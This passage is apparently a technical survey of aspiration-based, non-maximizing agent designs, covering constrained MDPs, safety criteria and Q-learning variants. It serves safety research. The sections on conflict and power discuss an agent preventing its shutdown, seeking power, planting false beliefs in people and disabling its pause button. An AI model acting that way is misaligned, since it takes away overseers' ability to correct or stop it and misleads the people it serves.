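If the top of the aspiration interval is the highest feasible return, the goal is to get at least the bottom of the interval, which is a form of satisficing. A maximizer would also meet this goal, but the algorithm may move away from maximizing as the episode goes on. For example, if the apple robot wants at least 2 apples on average, its interval is 2 to 6. If its free candidate is the bus, which can return 2 to 4, the interval shrinks to 2 to 4 and the linear program gives the bus probability 1. If the bus arrives in time, the center of the interval moves from 3 to 4.5 and the width stays at 2, so the aspiration at the market is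 3.5 to 5.5. Always buying two packs would return 6, which is now above the interval.

Quantilizers, another alternative to maximizers, choose at random from the best few percent of actions under a given base distribution. The algorithm does not include them as a special case, because its intervals can lose their upper ends in the way just described. With one metric, the agent can come closer to a quantilizer by stretching the interval along with the feasibility interval. The market aspiration would then be 3 to 6, and no return above the threshold would be excluded. With several metrics, this fails because of the uneven stretching that forces the algorithm to copy sets instead of mapping them.

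### Solving the whole problem in advance

Researchers in operations research and computer science had been solving much the same problem for decades under other names. In a constrained Markov decision process, the agent usually maximizes one expected total while keeping others within limits. If nothing is maximized, the remaining problem is to meet an aspiration with linear limits.

The standard method uses a single linear program for the whole world. Its unknowns are the state-action frequencies y(s,a), the expected number of times that the agent takes action a in state s. The agent must leave each state as often as it enters it or starts there:

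Σₐ y(s,a) = α(s) + Σₛ′,ₐ′ p(s|s′,a′) y(s′,a′)

Here α(s) is the probability of starting in s. Every expected total is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so limits on the totals are linear constraints. Given a solution to the program, the agent takes action a in state s with probability y(s,a) divided by the sum of y over all actions in s. The possible frequencies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, whose corners correspond to deterministic policies (*Robust Markov Decision Processes*, 2026).

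Etessami and colleagues used such a program to check whether one policy can give several events their required probabilities. In the basic case, where the events consist of reaching certain final states, they proved that whenever a suitable policy exists, the program finds one that needs no memory, in time polynomial in the size of the problem. They then extended the method to events that unfold over time, such as a server eventually answering every request, where the policy may need memory as well as randomness.

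This field, multi-objective model checking, is still active. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) supplies certificates that let a user check an answer without trusting the program that produced it. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Su, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes hard goals, which the policy must meet, from soft ones, which it may trade off. It applies this distinction to deciding when a self-driving car should switch from a learned controller to a simpler backup because its observations arrive late. The paper's software runs on graphics processors and handled larger models and more goals than the established tools Storm and PRISM.

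Randomization is essential for meeting such targets. Main and Randour (2025), in *Mixing Any Cocktail with Limited Ingredients*, describe a commuter who wants a better than 90% chance of reaching work within 40 minutes and an average journey below 27 minutes. No fixed plan meets both targets, whether the commuter takes the train, which a strike may delay, cycles, or switches between the two. The commuter can meet both by tossing a coin to choose between always waiting for the train and trying it twice before cycling. Main and Randour prove that if every policy has finite expected totals, a mix of at most d + 1 deterministic policies can produce any attainable combination of d expected totals. The agent only has to draw one of these policies at the start and follow it throughout.

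### Learning to reach a target set

A linear program needs a world model. *The Steering Approach for Multi-Criteria Reinforcement Learning* (Mannor and Shimkin, 2001) gives an algorithm for a world that is unknown at first and in which other agents may act unpredictably. It builds on approachability, a theory of repeated games in which a player tracks its average payoff so far and keeps steering it toward a target set. Because the target applies to the long-run average within a single run, the agent has to make up for a bad stretch later in the same run, which it would not have to do if the aspiration were for the expected total.

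Miryoosefi, Brantley and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Convex Constraints*, applied a similar idea to expected totals and allowed any convex target set. Their algorithm, ApproPO, turns the problem into a series of ordinary reinforcement learning tasks. In each round it sets a reward that penalizes the current violations, and a standard learner finds a good policy for that reward. The final policy draws one of the learned policies at random before each episode. For instance, if the tray robot learned to hurry in the first round, the next reward would penalize breakage, and the robot might learn to go slowly. An equal mix of these two policies would meet both limits.

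After T rounds, the distance from the target set is at most a term proportional to 1/√T plus an error that depends on how well the learner does and how accurately the algorithm measures each policy. Halving the first term takes four times as many rounds, and more rounds don't reduce the error. If the aim is only to reach the set, the learner just has to find a policy that passes a threshold for each reward, not the best policy.

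ApproPO was tested on a small grid in which a Mars rover has to reach a goal while keeping its probability of hitting a rock at or below 0.2. After about 8,000 steps of experience, ApproPO met this limit and earned about as much reward as RCPO, an existing constrained method. ApproPO could also require the rover to spread its visits over part of the grid, which RCPO could not.

Gattami, Bai and Aggarwal (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Constrained and Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, set up a game in which an opponent picks one of the constraints and the agent tries to do well on whichever it picks. They proved that a form of Q-learning, which estimates action values from experience, converges to an optimal policy for this problem. In *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (2025), the learner aims for a slightly stricter limit than required,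 so that it meets the required limit with high probability despite its estimation errors.

### What propagation adds and gives up

The main advantage of propagating an aspiration set over these methods is that the agent can postpone its decisions. The linear program fixes every probability before the episode starts, and it can easily include a secondary criterion only if that criterion is a weighted sum of the frequencies. ApproPO commits to one policy for the whole episode. An agent that propagates aspirations can use any rule to choose among its candidates at each step, even one that its designers change during the episode, and the guarantee still holds. This guarantee also has no error term that only more training can reduce.

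In return, it gives up some coverage, because the reference simplex can be much smaller than the feasibility set. For example, a tray robot that waits when the hall is clear and hurries when it is crowded succeeds with probability 0.5 and breaks the vase with probability 0.25, which is outside the triangle. That policy isn't useful, but in other tasks the simplex could leave out useful ones. The linear program covers every policy, determines with certainty whether an aspiration is feasible, and can find the best policy by a given measure. ApproPO needs no world model. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* suggests that learning the reference policies might take far fewer passes than ApproPO does, but this relies on the unproved conjecture about the search.

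*Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) also passes targets from state to state, as the SatisfIA work does. The agent chooses an action and a "value demand" for each possible next state, such that the reward plus the average demand is at least the current demand. It may set a higher demand for one next state and a lower one for another if that lowers its costs, whereas rescaling fixes the relative position in advance. McMahan wants policies without randomness because a car that changes lanes at random is hard to trust. Finding the best such policy is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently, but McMahan's algorithm gets close to the optimum in polynomial time.

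Apart from the long-run averages, the limits discussed so far apply to expected totals from the start of the episode, so a policy can meet them on average while violating them in some situations. In the crowded hall, the tray robot from the table succeeds with probability 0.75 and breaks the vase with probability 0.25, which violates both of the owner's limits. Its better results in the clear hall make up for this on average, but that doesn't help people in the crowded hall.

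Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, require the expected future cost to stay within a limit after every possible history, where the limit may depend on the current state. Their agent also carries a target from step to step, here a pair of numbers for reward and cost, and needs to remember nothing else. In one of their examples, two starting states lead to the same third state, where the agent can earn a reward at a cost that only one of the starting states allows. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward when the limit permits, but a memoryless agent can never take it. Their algorithm finds, in polynomial time, a policy with nearly the best reward and only slight violations of the limits, while finding even a nearly optimal memoryless policy is NP-hard.

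The stricter requirement can also rule out every policy. In the crowded hall, a success probability of 0.8 requires hurrying at least 60% of the time, while a breakage probability of 0.15 allows hurrying at most 30%. To set limits that can also be met there, an owner would have to decide in advance how much more breakage, or how much less success, to accept in a crowd.

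## Choosing the safer of the adequate actions

Whether the apple robot meets its target of 2.5 by taking the bus or by mixing walking with staying at home depends on its secondary criterion. The case for aspirations as a safety measure rests mostly on that criterion. As the SatisfIA researchers make it, the argument goes like this:

1. Many policies meet an aspiration, while usually only one or a few maximize an objective.
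2. Some of the policies that meet the aspiration are safer than others.
3. General measures, such as how much the agent could change its surroundings, can pick out the safer ones without knowledge of human values.
4. The agent can therefore do its task more safely than a maximizer would.

### Testing the argument

A geometric argument supports the claim that many policies can meet the target. Each policy can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension for every probability that the agent can set freely. The policies whose expected return equals the target typically form a surface with one dimension fewer than the space, and a target range gives this surface some thickness. Maximizing policies are usually at a single corner of the space. But a target at the very top of the feasibility interval leaves only the maximizing policies, and even a moderate target may leave a single adequate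 action in the last steps of an episode.

Some tasks, such as buying apples, have safe adequate policies, but a client could also ask for something that no plan can deliver safely. It also matters how common dangerous plans are among the adequate ones. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* argues that choosing at random among adequate actions is itself a useful safety measure, because a random action is very unlikely to be unusual in a harmful way.

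Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give this idea a formal setting in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Under their conditions, an agent that acts without any knowledge of its surroundings is useless but benign. A humanoid robot with an untrained network, for example, falls over and stays down. Under the same conditions, a highly capable agent that maximizes a fixed score for outcomes causes a catastrophe unless its designers put a prohibitive amount of information into the score.

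An aspiration-based agent, however, uses its world model to find the actions that can meet the target and only then randomizes. If only very competent plans meet the target, a randomly chosen one will be very competent too. In a discussion of the project's posts, one of the SatisfIA researchers conceded that unsafe ways of meeting a goal may be too common for random choice to avoid, and gave this as the reason for wanting explicit criteria.

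The researchers' working hypothesis, which they have not yet shown to be true, is that general measures can identify the safer of the adequate actions. These measures include change to the environment, the novelty of the agent's behavior, the randomness of its decisions and its capacity to alter the world drastically.

Even if all this holds, the conclusion rests on a comparison with a maximizer that has no safety measure. Designers can subtract the same measures from a maximizer's reward. They then have to choose how heavily to weight safety against reward, and a large enough extra reward will outweigh the penalty. An aspiration-based agent gains nothing by exceeding its target, so it has no such reason to take risks. But it won't fall short of the target for the sake of safety, even if every plan that meets the target is dangerous.

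### Criteria that look one step ahead

Heitzig (2024), in *[Aspiration-based designs] 3. Performance and safety criteria, and aspiration intervals*, starts with simple illustrative criteria. The agent can calculate them from numbers it already has, and each is scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

- The distance of the action's aspiration from the state's: [(τ(s,a) − τ(s)) / (Vmax(s) − Vmin(s))]².
- The extremity of the aspiration: the squared distance between τ(s,a) and the midpoint of the action's feasibility interval, relative to the width of the interval.
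- The extremity of the reward: the squared distance between the action's immediate reward and the middle of the range of possible rewards, again on a relative scale.

The distance criterion concerns performance, but it doesn't always keep the variance of the return low. A small distance should help, because mixing two actions whose aspirations lie far from the state's makes the return vary a lot. With a target of 2.5 apples, however, the bus has an aspiration of 2.5 and gets the best possible score, 0, while walking scores about 0.007 and staying at home about 0.17. Yet the bus plan has a variance of 4.25, and the mix of walking and staying at home has a variance of only 1.25. The criterion doesn't account for the risk that the bus is late, because that risk comes after the choice.

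The two extremity criteria are meant to keep the agent moderate. In the researchers' test case, an agent has seven days to bring home 14 apples. Each day it can harvest up to six apples or eat up to six, and nothing depends on chance. Two apples a day would do. Minimizing each criterion gives these harvests instead:

| Criterion | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 | Day 6 | Day 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
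| Extremity of aspiration | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Extremity of reward | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |

If an agent harvests a apples on the first day, it can still end the week with anything from a − 36 to a + 36. This interval contains 14 for every possible a, so the agent can meet its aspiration of 14 whichever action it takes. The interval's midpoint is a, and the agent keeps its later aspirations moderate by bringing that midpoint as close as possible to 14. To do this, it must take the most extreme action available, which is to harvest six apples. Its aspiration then falls to 8, so it harvests six again, and on the third day it needs only two more.

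An agent that minimizes the extremity of the reward does nothing for as long as it can. On the fourth day it can still idle, because harvesting six apples on each of the remaining three days would give it 18. On the fifth day idling would leave at most 12, so it harvests two, the smallest number that still lets it reach 14. It then has to harvest six on both remaining days.

Adding the two criteria doesn't solve the problem. Without the scaling, the agent minimizes (τ − a)² + a², where τ is its aspiration for the day. On the first day, harvesting six gives 64 + 36 = 100 and harvesting five gives 81 + 25 = 106, so the agent still starts with six. It then harvests four, two and one, and picks the last apple at some point in the remaining three days.

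These failures come from looking at one day at a time. If the agent squared its daily harvests and added them up for the whole week, it would get 76 for either plan in the table, 58 for the combined criterion and 28 for two apples a day.

### Criteria that look further ahead

Farsighted criteria take later steps into account, and recursions like the Bellman equation keep the calculation manageable. For the variance, the agent calculates the expected square of the return:

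M(s,a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [r² + 2r V(s′) + M(s′)]

Here r is the reward for the step, V(s′) is the expected return from the next state under the agent's own later choices, and M(s′) is the average of M over those choices. The variance is M(s,a) minus the square of the expected return. For the bus, M is 2/3 × (¼ × 36 + ¾ × 9) = 10.5. Subtracting 2.5² gives a variance of 4.25, so the late bus does affect this criterion.

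The disordering potential is about safety. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried to, or if it broke down in the worst way. The idea is to keep the agent out of states from which it could cause chaos. Unpredictability here means Shannon entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The agent calculates it backward from the final states, where it is 0:

H(s,a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) [H(s′) − log₂ p(s′|s,a)]

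H(s) = log₂ Σₐ 2^H(s,a)

At the market the robot can buy one pack or two, so the potential there is 1 bit. Walking always leads to the market, so its potential is also 1 bit. Taking the bus adds uncertainty about its arrival, which raises the potential to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Staying at home has a potential of 0 bits. The potential at home is therefore log₂(2 + 3 + 1) = 2.58 bits. To cause the most disorder, the robot would take the bus half the time, walk a third of the time and otherwise stay at home. In a world without chance, the potential is the logarithm of the number of paths open to the agent.

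The potential depends on the most disordering policy, not the agent's own, so computing it takes just one backward pass before the episode. But it doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless disorder. Being able to put a pack of cards into any order gives a robot about 226 bits of potential, while a switch that can flood a valley adds 1 bit, unless the flood opens up further possibilities. The recursion also counts actions separately when they have the same effect, so a second, identical button raises the potential.

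A different criterion compares the agent with a default policy π₀, for example one learned from watching people do similar tasks. It adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, over the rest of the episode:

D(s,a) = log [p̂ / π₀(a|s)] + Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) D(s′)

The agent doesn't know how likely it is to take an action while it is still picking candidates, so it uses an estimate p̂. With d metrics there are d + 2 candidates, and the suggested estimate is 1/(d + 2). With one metric, p̂ is 1/3, so an action that people take a third of the time contributes 0 to the sum, and one that they take once in a thousand times contributes 5.8. This term steers the agent away from strange behavior, but the agent is only as safe as the people it learned from, and the term also penalizes unusual solutions that are safer.

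The researchers also propose the expected distance between the final state and the initial one. If s′ is final, the agent counts its distance from the start, and otherwise it carries on with the expected distance from s′ under its own policy:

T(s,a) = Σₛ′ p(s′|s,a) × [d(s′,s₀) if s′ is final, otherwise T(s′)]

Someone has to define the distance d between two states of the world, and that definition can reintroduce human values. A purely geometric distance, for example, might rate moving a chair as a bigger change than breaking a vase. Damage that the agent repairs before the end doesn't count.

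All of these criteria except the disordering potential depend on what the agent will do later, so to use them the agent needs the probabilities of all its later actions. The basic algorithm only has to draw one action at a time.

### Why the agent shouldn't minimize

The researchers advise against minimizing any of the criteria they define. If the agent only accepts actions with the lowest score on one criterion, few may be left to compare on the others, especially late in an episode. A more basic problem is that a safety score is itself an objective, and its designers will probably have forgotten something, so minimizing it would risk the same problems that led the project to give up maximizing rewards.

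The agent is therefore supposed to draw each candidate at random, with better scores making an action more likely. Under the softmin rule, the probability of an action is proportional to

exp[−β Σⱼ αⱼ gⱼ(a)]

where gⱼ are the criteria, αⱼ their weights, and β determines how strongly the scores count. Suppose the robot uses only the disordering potential to draw the candidate that it may pick from all its actions. With β = 1, it draws staying at home with probability 0.64, walking with 0.23 and the bus with 0.13. With β = 5, it draws staying at home more than 99% of the time. Whatever it draws, it still balances the candidate with another action if necessary, so the average remains 2.5. Since nobody knows the right β in advance, the researchers suggest fixing the odds between the most and least likely actions and calculating β from that.

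Marklund and colleagues offer some theoretical support for this moderation. They consider an agent that pursues an imperfect score but is penalized for moving away from the best uninformed behavior. They prove that, under a mild condition, some score and some amount of optimization pressure let the agent do better than an uninformed one, however little information the score may carry. The theorem doesn't provide a way to find either.

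Choosing actions at random also carries a risk that accumulates over an episode. If the softmin rule leaves a 1% chance of a disastrous action at every step, the agent has about a 63% chance of taking at least one within 100 steps.

Filters can deal with this when a criterion recognizes the danger. The agent might keep only the actions whose score on the first criterion is in the lowest tenth of the range between the best and worst scores, filter the rest by a second criterion, and use the last one in a softmin draw. Filtering also prevents the agent from making up for a terrible score on one criterion with an excellent score on another. A weighted sum allows exactly that. If one action scores 0 and 0.9 on two criteria and another scores 0.5 on both, an equally weighted sum favors the first action, although it is nearly as bad as possible by one criterion. Using the worse of the two scores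 favors the second. The researchers borrow a formula from economics that covers both rules and everything in between:

L = 1 − [Σᵢ bᵢ (1 − Lᵢ)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The weights bᵢ add up to 1. With ρ = 1 this is the weighted sum, and as ρ goes to minus infinity it approaches the worst single score.

These rules do not protect against a danger that none of the criteria capture. The agent's only protection then is its randomness, and some of the team regard the benefit of randomness as an intuition.

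### Conflict and power

A reader of the project's posts objected that the real problem is conflicting goals, not maximization. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips may still expect people to shut it down, and incapacitating them first may be the surest way to get its paperclips.

One of the researchers agreed that this is a severe problem and said aspirations may be necessary for safety but are not a complete plan. The researcher thought the agent should refuse such a task because it would interfere with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve each plan made by the most powerful systems. This division of labor is reasonable, but it shifts much of the difficulty to deciding which tasks to refuse. Recognizing that a task conflicts with what people want requires knowing what they want, and the general criteria were supposed to work without this knowledge.

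The objection is also weaker against an "exactly" goal than against a goal of making success as likely as possible. If the world model includes a chance of shutdown, the agent can aim for more paperclips in the runs where it isn't shut down and still meet the target on average, so it doesn't need to prevent the shutdown. But the guarantee doesn't discourage it from doing so, and if the target is so high that the agent can meet it only by never being shut down, it has to prevent the shutdown.

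The AI safety researcher Alex Turner has argued that satisficers and quantilizers also tend to seek power. Roughly, more plans lead through situations with many options than through situations with few, so an agent with a modest goal is still likely to end up with a plan that gains resources or control. The SatisfIA team replies that this argument seems to assume a random choice among the adequate plans, while their agent would use explicit criteria to choose. This reply works only if the criteria distinguish plans that gain power from plans that don't. The disordering potential is loosely related to power, and the team was looking at more direct measures, such as the number of states the agent can reach. Counting these states is impractical in a large world, so they hoped to approximate the number.

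### Measuring people's power instead

In later work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) consider a robot whose only task is to preserve and increase people's power. To measure a person's power, the robot estimates the probability that the person can reach each goal they might have. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2. Someone who can bring about any of four outcomes for certain has 2 bits of power. Someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, has 0 bits, because the squares add up to 4 × (½)² = 1 and the logarithm of 1 is 0.

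The group total gives most weight to the people with the least power. If two people have 1 bit of power each, the robot can't make up for taking one person's last bit by giving the other more, however much it gives. The robot softly maximizes the long-term total.

A test of this approach used a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. The robot didn't know the goal, but in all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way.

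The analysis of other situations is less reassuring. The robot might give people false beliefs about each other if doing so helps those people reach their goals. It would usually disable a button that destroys it, and if it considered itself very useful, it might disable its pause button too. It could also gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by doing research that only it can understand.

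According to the abstract of Heitzig's talk in Lummis (2025), *GSAI Seminar October 2025*, an agent that fully maximized the measure would be guaranteed not to disempower humanity, but only relative to its world model and this definition of power. The agent maximizes softly because the model or the definition could be wrong. Heitzig and Potham (2026) warn that training might produce a convenient but inaccurate world model, particularly of how people behave, and call for independent attempts to find faults in the whole approach.

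This work relaxes the project's rule against maximizing and also requires more knowledge about people than the earlier criteria did. The robot needs a set of possible goals, a model of how people would pursue each one, and a way to tell who counts as human, though it doesn't have to know what anyone actually wants.

Neither paper compares the two kinds of agent, so this doesn't show that aspirations fail. An aspiration-based agent could use human power as a secondary criterion, since its guarantee holds however it picks candidates. Heitzig and Potham mention using the measure as a constraint, for example by requiring that long-term human power never falls below its initial level while the robot optimizes something else, though they note that this may be impossible to satisfy. Making human power one of the evaluation metrics would be harder, because the aspiration proofs assume that each transition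 changes a metric by a fixed amount, whereas people's power in a given state depends on what the robot will do next.

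## Learning to meet an aspiration by Q-learning

An agent without a world model has to estimate its feasibility intervals from experience, and for much of its training the estimates are wrong. Dumas designed three such agents during the 2023 internship. This early work was Dumas's first reinforcement learning project and used a few very small test worlds. The agents did fairly well on bandit problems and worse on anything more complex.

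### Estimating values from experience

All three agents are variants of Q-learning, which keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) for every action in every state. After each step, the agent forms a new estimate from the reward it has just received and the best value in the next state:

y = r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)

It then moves the old estimate part of the way toward y:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [y − Q(s,a)]

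The learning rate α lies between 0 and 1. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability it picks an action at random so that it keeps trying the alternatives.

Suppose the garden robot starts with every estimate at 0 and uses α = ½ without discounting. It walks to the orchard, gets its reward of 1 and finds the gate open. Both trees still have an estimate of 0, so y is 1 and the estimate for walking rises to 0.5. The robot picks the large tree, gets 8, and raises the estimate for that tree to 4. If the next episode goes the same way, y for walking is 1 + 4 = 5, and the estimate rises to 2.75. The true value of walking under the best policy is 5. Each visit carries information about a later reward back by only one step, so estimates that start at zero can stay too low for a long time.

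If the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace, the table converges to the values of the best policy. But most interesting problems have too many states for a table. A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs a value for each action. Training reduces the squared difference between these outputs and y. To stabilize training, the agent stores past transitions and learns from random samples of them, and calculates y with an older copy of the network that it updates only occasionally.

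### A fixed position between worst and best

Dumas's simplest design changes one term. Instead of the best value in the next state, the agent uses a point between the worst and the best:

y = r + γ [(1 − λ) minₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + λ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

With λ = 1 this is ordinary Q-learning, and with λ = 0 the agent minimizes. Dumas calls λ the local relative aspiration. The agent also uses λ to choose actions. In each state it looks for an action whose value is exactly a fraction λ of the way from the lowest action value to the highest. If there is none, it chooses randomly between the actions with the closest values above and below that point. For example, if three actions are worth 0, 4 and 10 and λ is ½, the point is 5, so the agent takes the second action with probability 5/6 and the third with probability 1/6.

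Like Q-learning, this rule makes the learned values converge. According to Dumas, another intern proved this for every λ. Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues had already proved convergence for the same update in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (2019). They designed it to protect systems such as power grids against an attacker who takes control at the next step with probability 1 − λ and does as much damage as possible. Their agent takes the worst case into account when it learns but still picks the best action, whereas Dumas's agent mixes good actions with bad ones.

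*Balanced Q-learning* (2021) mixes the same two terms but adjusts their weights during training. Its proof shows why such updates converge. If two Q-tables differ by at most 1 in every entry, their maxima differ by at most 1, and so do their minima and any fixed mix of the two. With a discount factor of 0.9, one round of updates leaves a difference of at most 0.9, the next at most 0.81, and so on, so the tables approach the same limit whatever their starting values.

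However, λ doesn't determine the return in any simple way. In Dumas's example, the agent first chooses between stopping with nothing and going on to a second state, where it can get 0 or 20 and averages 20λ. Since stopping is worth 0 and going on is worth 20λ, the agent goes on with probability λ, and its expected return is λ × 20λ = 20λ².

With λ = ½, the agent averages 5, only a quarter of the maximum. To average 10, it would need λ ≈ 0.71. If it had to make ten such decisions in a row to reach the 20, it would average only about 7 even with λ = 0.9. Where actions affect only the immediate reward, as in a repeated bandit, the average return increases linearly with λ, so λ = ½ gives a return halfway between the lowest and the highest. In other environments, a designer who wants a particular return would have to find the right λ by trial and error, retraining the agent for each attempt.

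A fixed λ also makes behavior more random than it needs to be. *Aspiration-based Q-Learning* gives an example in which an agent can get a total reward of exactly 2 by taking the same action twice. That action is the best one at the first step and the worst one at the second, so λ would have to change from 1 to 0. An agent with a fixed λ can only average 2, by choosing its action with a coin toss at each step.

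### Three test worlds

Dumas tested the deep versions of the agents in three small worlds, with rewards on a scale where the maximizing policy gets 1:

- In the iterated bandit, the agent chooses among the same arms for a fixed number of rounds. Each arm pays a fixed amount plus random noise, and the agent sees only how many rounds it has played.
- In the boat race, the agent moves around a small grid. It gets 3 for each move onto an arrow tile in the direction of the arrow and −1 for any other move, so going round and round the course is an optimal strategy.
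- In the empty grid, the agent has to cross a room to a goal square. It gets nothing until it arrives, and then 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed steps it has used. If it runs out of time, it gets 0.

Unless Dumas notes otherwise, each reported return is an average over ten learning runs, with 100 evaluations after each run.

The agents with a fixed λ behaved much as the theory predicts. Their return rose linearly with λ in the bandit and roughly with the square of λ in the boat race. In the empty grid the curve also looked quadratic, but it was noisy and dropped at λ = 1. At that setting the agent is a plain maximizing DQN, so the aspiration can't have caused the drop. The underlying learning algorithm was unstable in this grid, and Dumas had no time to tune it.

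### Rescaling with three learned values

To aim for a stated return, the agent needs to change λ from step to step. Dumas's second design, aspiration rescaling, works out a new λ after each action. It uses three learned values for every action:

- Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a and then follows its own policy.
- Qhigh(s,a) is the expected return if it takes a, then the best action at the next step, and then follows its own policy.
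- Qlow(s,a) is the same with the worst action at the next step.

After taking action a, the agent calculates how far Q lies between the other two, and it gives its aspiration the same relative position in the next state:

λ = [Q(s,a) − Qlow(s,a)] / [Qhigh(s,a) − Qlow(s,a)]

τ(s′) = minₐ′ Q(s′,a′) + λ [maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − minₐ′ Q(s′,a′)]

The planning algorithm rescales aspirations in much the same way, but the bounds of its intervals come from minimizing and maximizing for the rest of the episode, so they don't depend on the agent's policy. In the Q-learning algorithm, the bounds assume that the agent departs from its policy for only one step. They therefore depend on the policy, which depends on the aspirations, which in turn depend on the bounds, and all three change during training.

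The agent has to learn Qhigh and Qlow alongside Q, because calculating them from Q would require the probabilities of the next states, which it doesn't know. To stop the agent from swinging between maximizing and minimizing, Dumas also added a smoothing parameter μ, which pulls each new λ toward the previous one.

In the bandit, the agent set its sights too low because its learned values were too low. Suppose it has ten rounds, wants a total of 5, and has so far learned values between 0.1 and 0.3. Rescaling puts the next aspiration somewhere between these two numbers, so after a single round the agent has given up nearly all of its target. Dumas corrected this by carrying the unassigned part forward:

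τ ← [τ(s) − Q(s,a)] / γ + τ(s′)

If the agent takes the action worth 0.3 and rescaling gives 0.2, the new aspiration without discounting is 5 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 4.9. This is far above every learned value, so the agent then takes the highest-reward arm.

Training followed the same pattern for every target. At first, the agent began each episode with maximizing actions and ended up far above its aspiration. Later it learned to avoid rewards toward the end of the episode, which brought its average return down to roughly the right level. It still collected too much reward early and compensated by holding back late, much like the apple harvester that takes six apples a day and then stops.

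### Why hard updates were steadier

Dumas then compared rescaling with hard updates, which simply subtract each reward from the remaining target. A parameter ρ blends the two rules, with ρ = 0 for a pure hard update and ρ = 1 for a rule that is equivalent to rescaling on average. For each combination of ρ and μ, Dumas trained and evaluated agents with ten different aspirations and calculated

error = √[ Σᵢ (E[Gᵢ] − τᵢ)² / n ]

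where τᵢ is one of the n aspirations and E[Gᵢ] is the average return of the agent that had it. An agent that always met its target on average would score 0. Keeping ρ small turned out to be crucial for a low error, while μ had no clear effect.

This result is surprising at first, since hard updates can miss the target on average even when the agent knows every value exactly. But they let the agent recover from errors. Suppose an agent plays ten rounds with a target of 5 and can get either 0 or 1 in each. If its values are too low, it may start by taking 1 every time. After five rounds, subtracting these rewards has brought its aspiration down to 0, and it can take 0 for the rest of the episode. Pure rescaling never uses the rewards the agent has received, so it cannot correct errors this way.

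The test worlds also suited hard updates. The two rules give different results only when chance affects rewards or next states. Moves in the boat race and the empty grid have fixed effects, and the noise in the bandit never changes which choices the agent has later. The experiments therefore exposed rescaling's sensitivity to wrong values but hardly included the situations where rescaling should do better than subtraction.

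### Two bounds, trained separately

In the third design, from the end of the internship, the bounds come from two other agents rather than from the agent's own changing policy. These two agents learn separately, with fixed relative aspirations λ⁻ and a higher λ⁺. Their values Q⁻ and Q⁺ serve as the lower and upper bounds for an agent that rescales its aspiration between them. This agent doesn't have to learn a separate Q. If its aspiration lies between the two bounds for an action, the action's value is the aspiration, and otherwise it is the nearer bound.

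In the garden robot example, setting λ⁻ = ¼ and λ⁺ = ¾ changes the orchard's bounds from 2 and 8 to 3.5 and 6.5. Walking is worth 1 plus half of the orchard's value, so its bounds are 2.75 and 4.25. If the robot aims for an average return of 3.5, halfway between walking's bounds, its aspiration in the orchard is also halfway between the bounds there, at 5. It meets this by picking the large tree half the time, for a return of 1 + ½ × 5 = 3.5. The bounds also keep the robot from extremes, since it picks the large tree with a probability between ¼ and ¾ for any feasible aspiration. However, they narrow the range of possible targets in the yard from 2 to 5 down to about 2.8 to 3.9.

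With this design, the target can change without retraining, because neither bound depends on it, whereas the design with three learned values needs a new training run for each target. The two bounds are trained independently, so they can't destabilize each other, and designers can use any suitable algorithm to train them. Designers can also use a secondary criterion to choose among the mixes of actions that meet the aspiration. The planning algorithm later relied on the same freedom.

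The tests of this design give the clearest evidence about what goes wrong in learning. After 100,000 training steps in the bandit and the boat race, the two bound agents had already settled on their final policies, but their value estimates were still too low, and hard updates worked better than rescaling. After a million steps, hard updates performed about the same as before, and rescaling had caught up because the extra training had improved the value estimates it relies on.

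The design did badly in the empty grid. Dumas suggests that the two bound agents may have seen different parts of the grid. The one that learned the lower bound mostly stayed in the top left corner, where its return was sure to be low, while the other headed for the goal. An agent that rescales between them can reach places that one of them has rarely visited, where that agent's bound is poorly estimated. Dumas proposes training both sets of values further on the states that the combined agent visits, but didn't test the explanation or the remedy.

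### Ranking and accuracy

A maximizer can succeed with badly wrong values because it only has to know which action is best. An agent with an aspiration also has to know how much each action is worth. Suppose the garden robot has learned values that are all half the true ones. Sweeping then appears to be worth 1.5 instead of 3, walking at most 2.5 instead of 5, and the two trees 1 and 4 instead of 2 and 8. A maximizer still walks and picks the large tree, which gives it the highest possible average of 5.

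A robot that rescales between these halved values can miss its target by a wide margin. A target of 2.25 lies 5/6 of the way up the supposed interval for walking, which runs from 1 to 2.5. In the orchard, the robot therefore picks the large tree with probability 5/6, for a true average of 7 there and 1 + ½ × 7 = 4.5 overall, which is twice the target. A target of 4 appears to be out of reach, so the robot maximizes and gets 5.

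*Aspiration-based Q-Learning* compares the methods along these lines:

| Method | What the agent learns | What has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | The values of the best policy | Which action is best in each state |
| Hard updates | The values of its own policy | The values, unless the agent can make up for errors later |
| Rescaling | Its own values and two bounds | All three sets of values |

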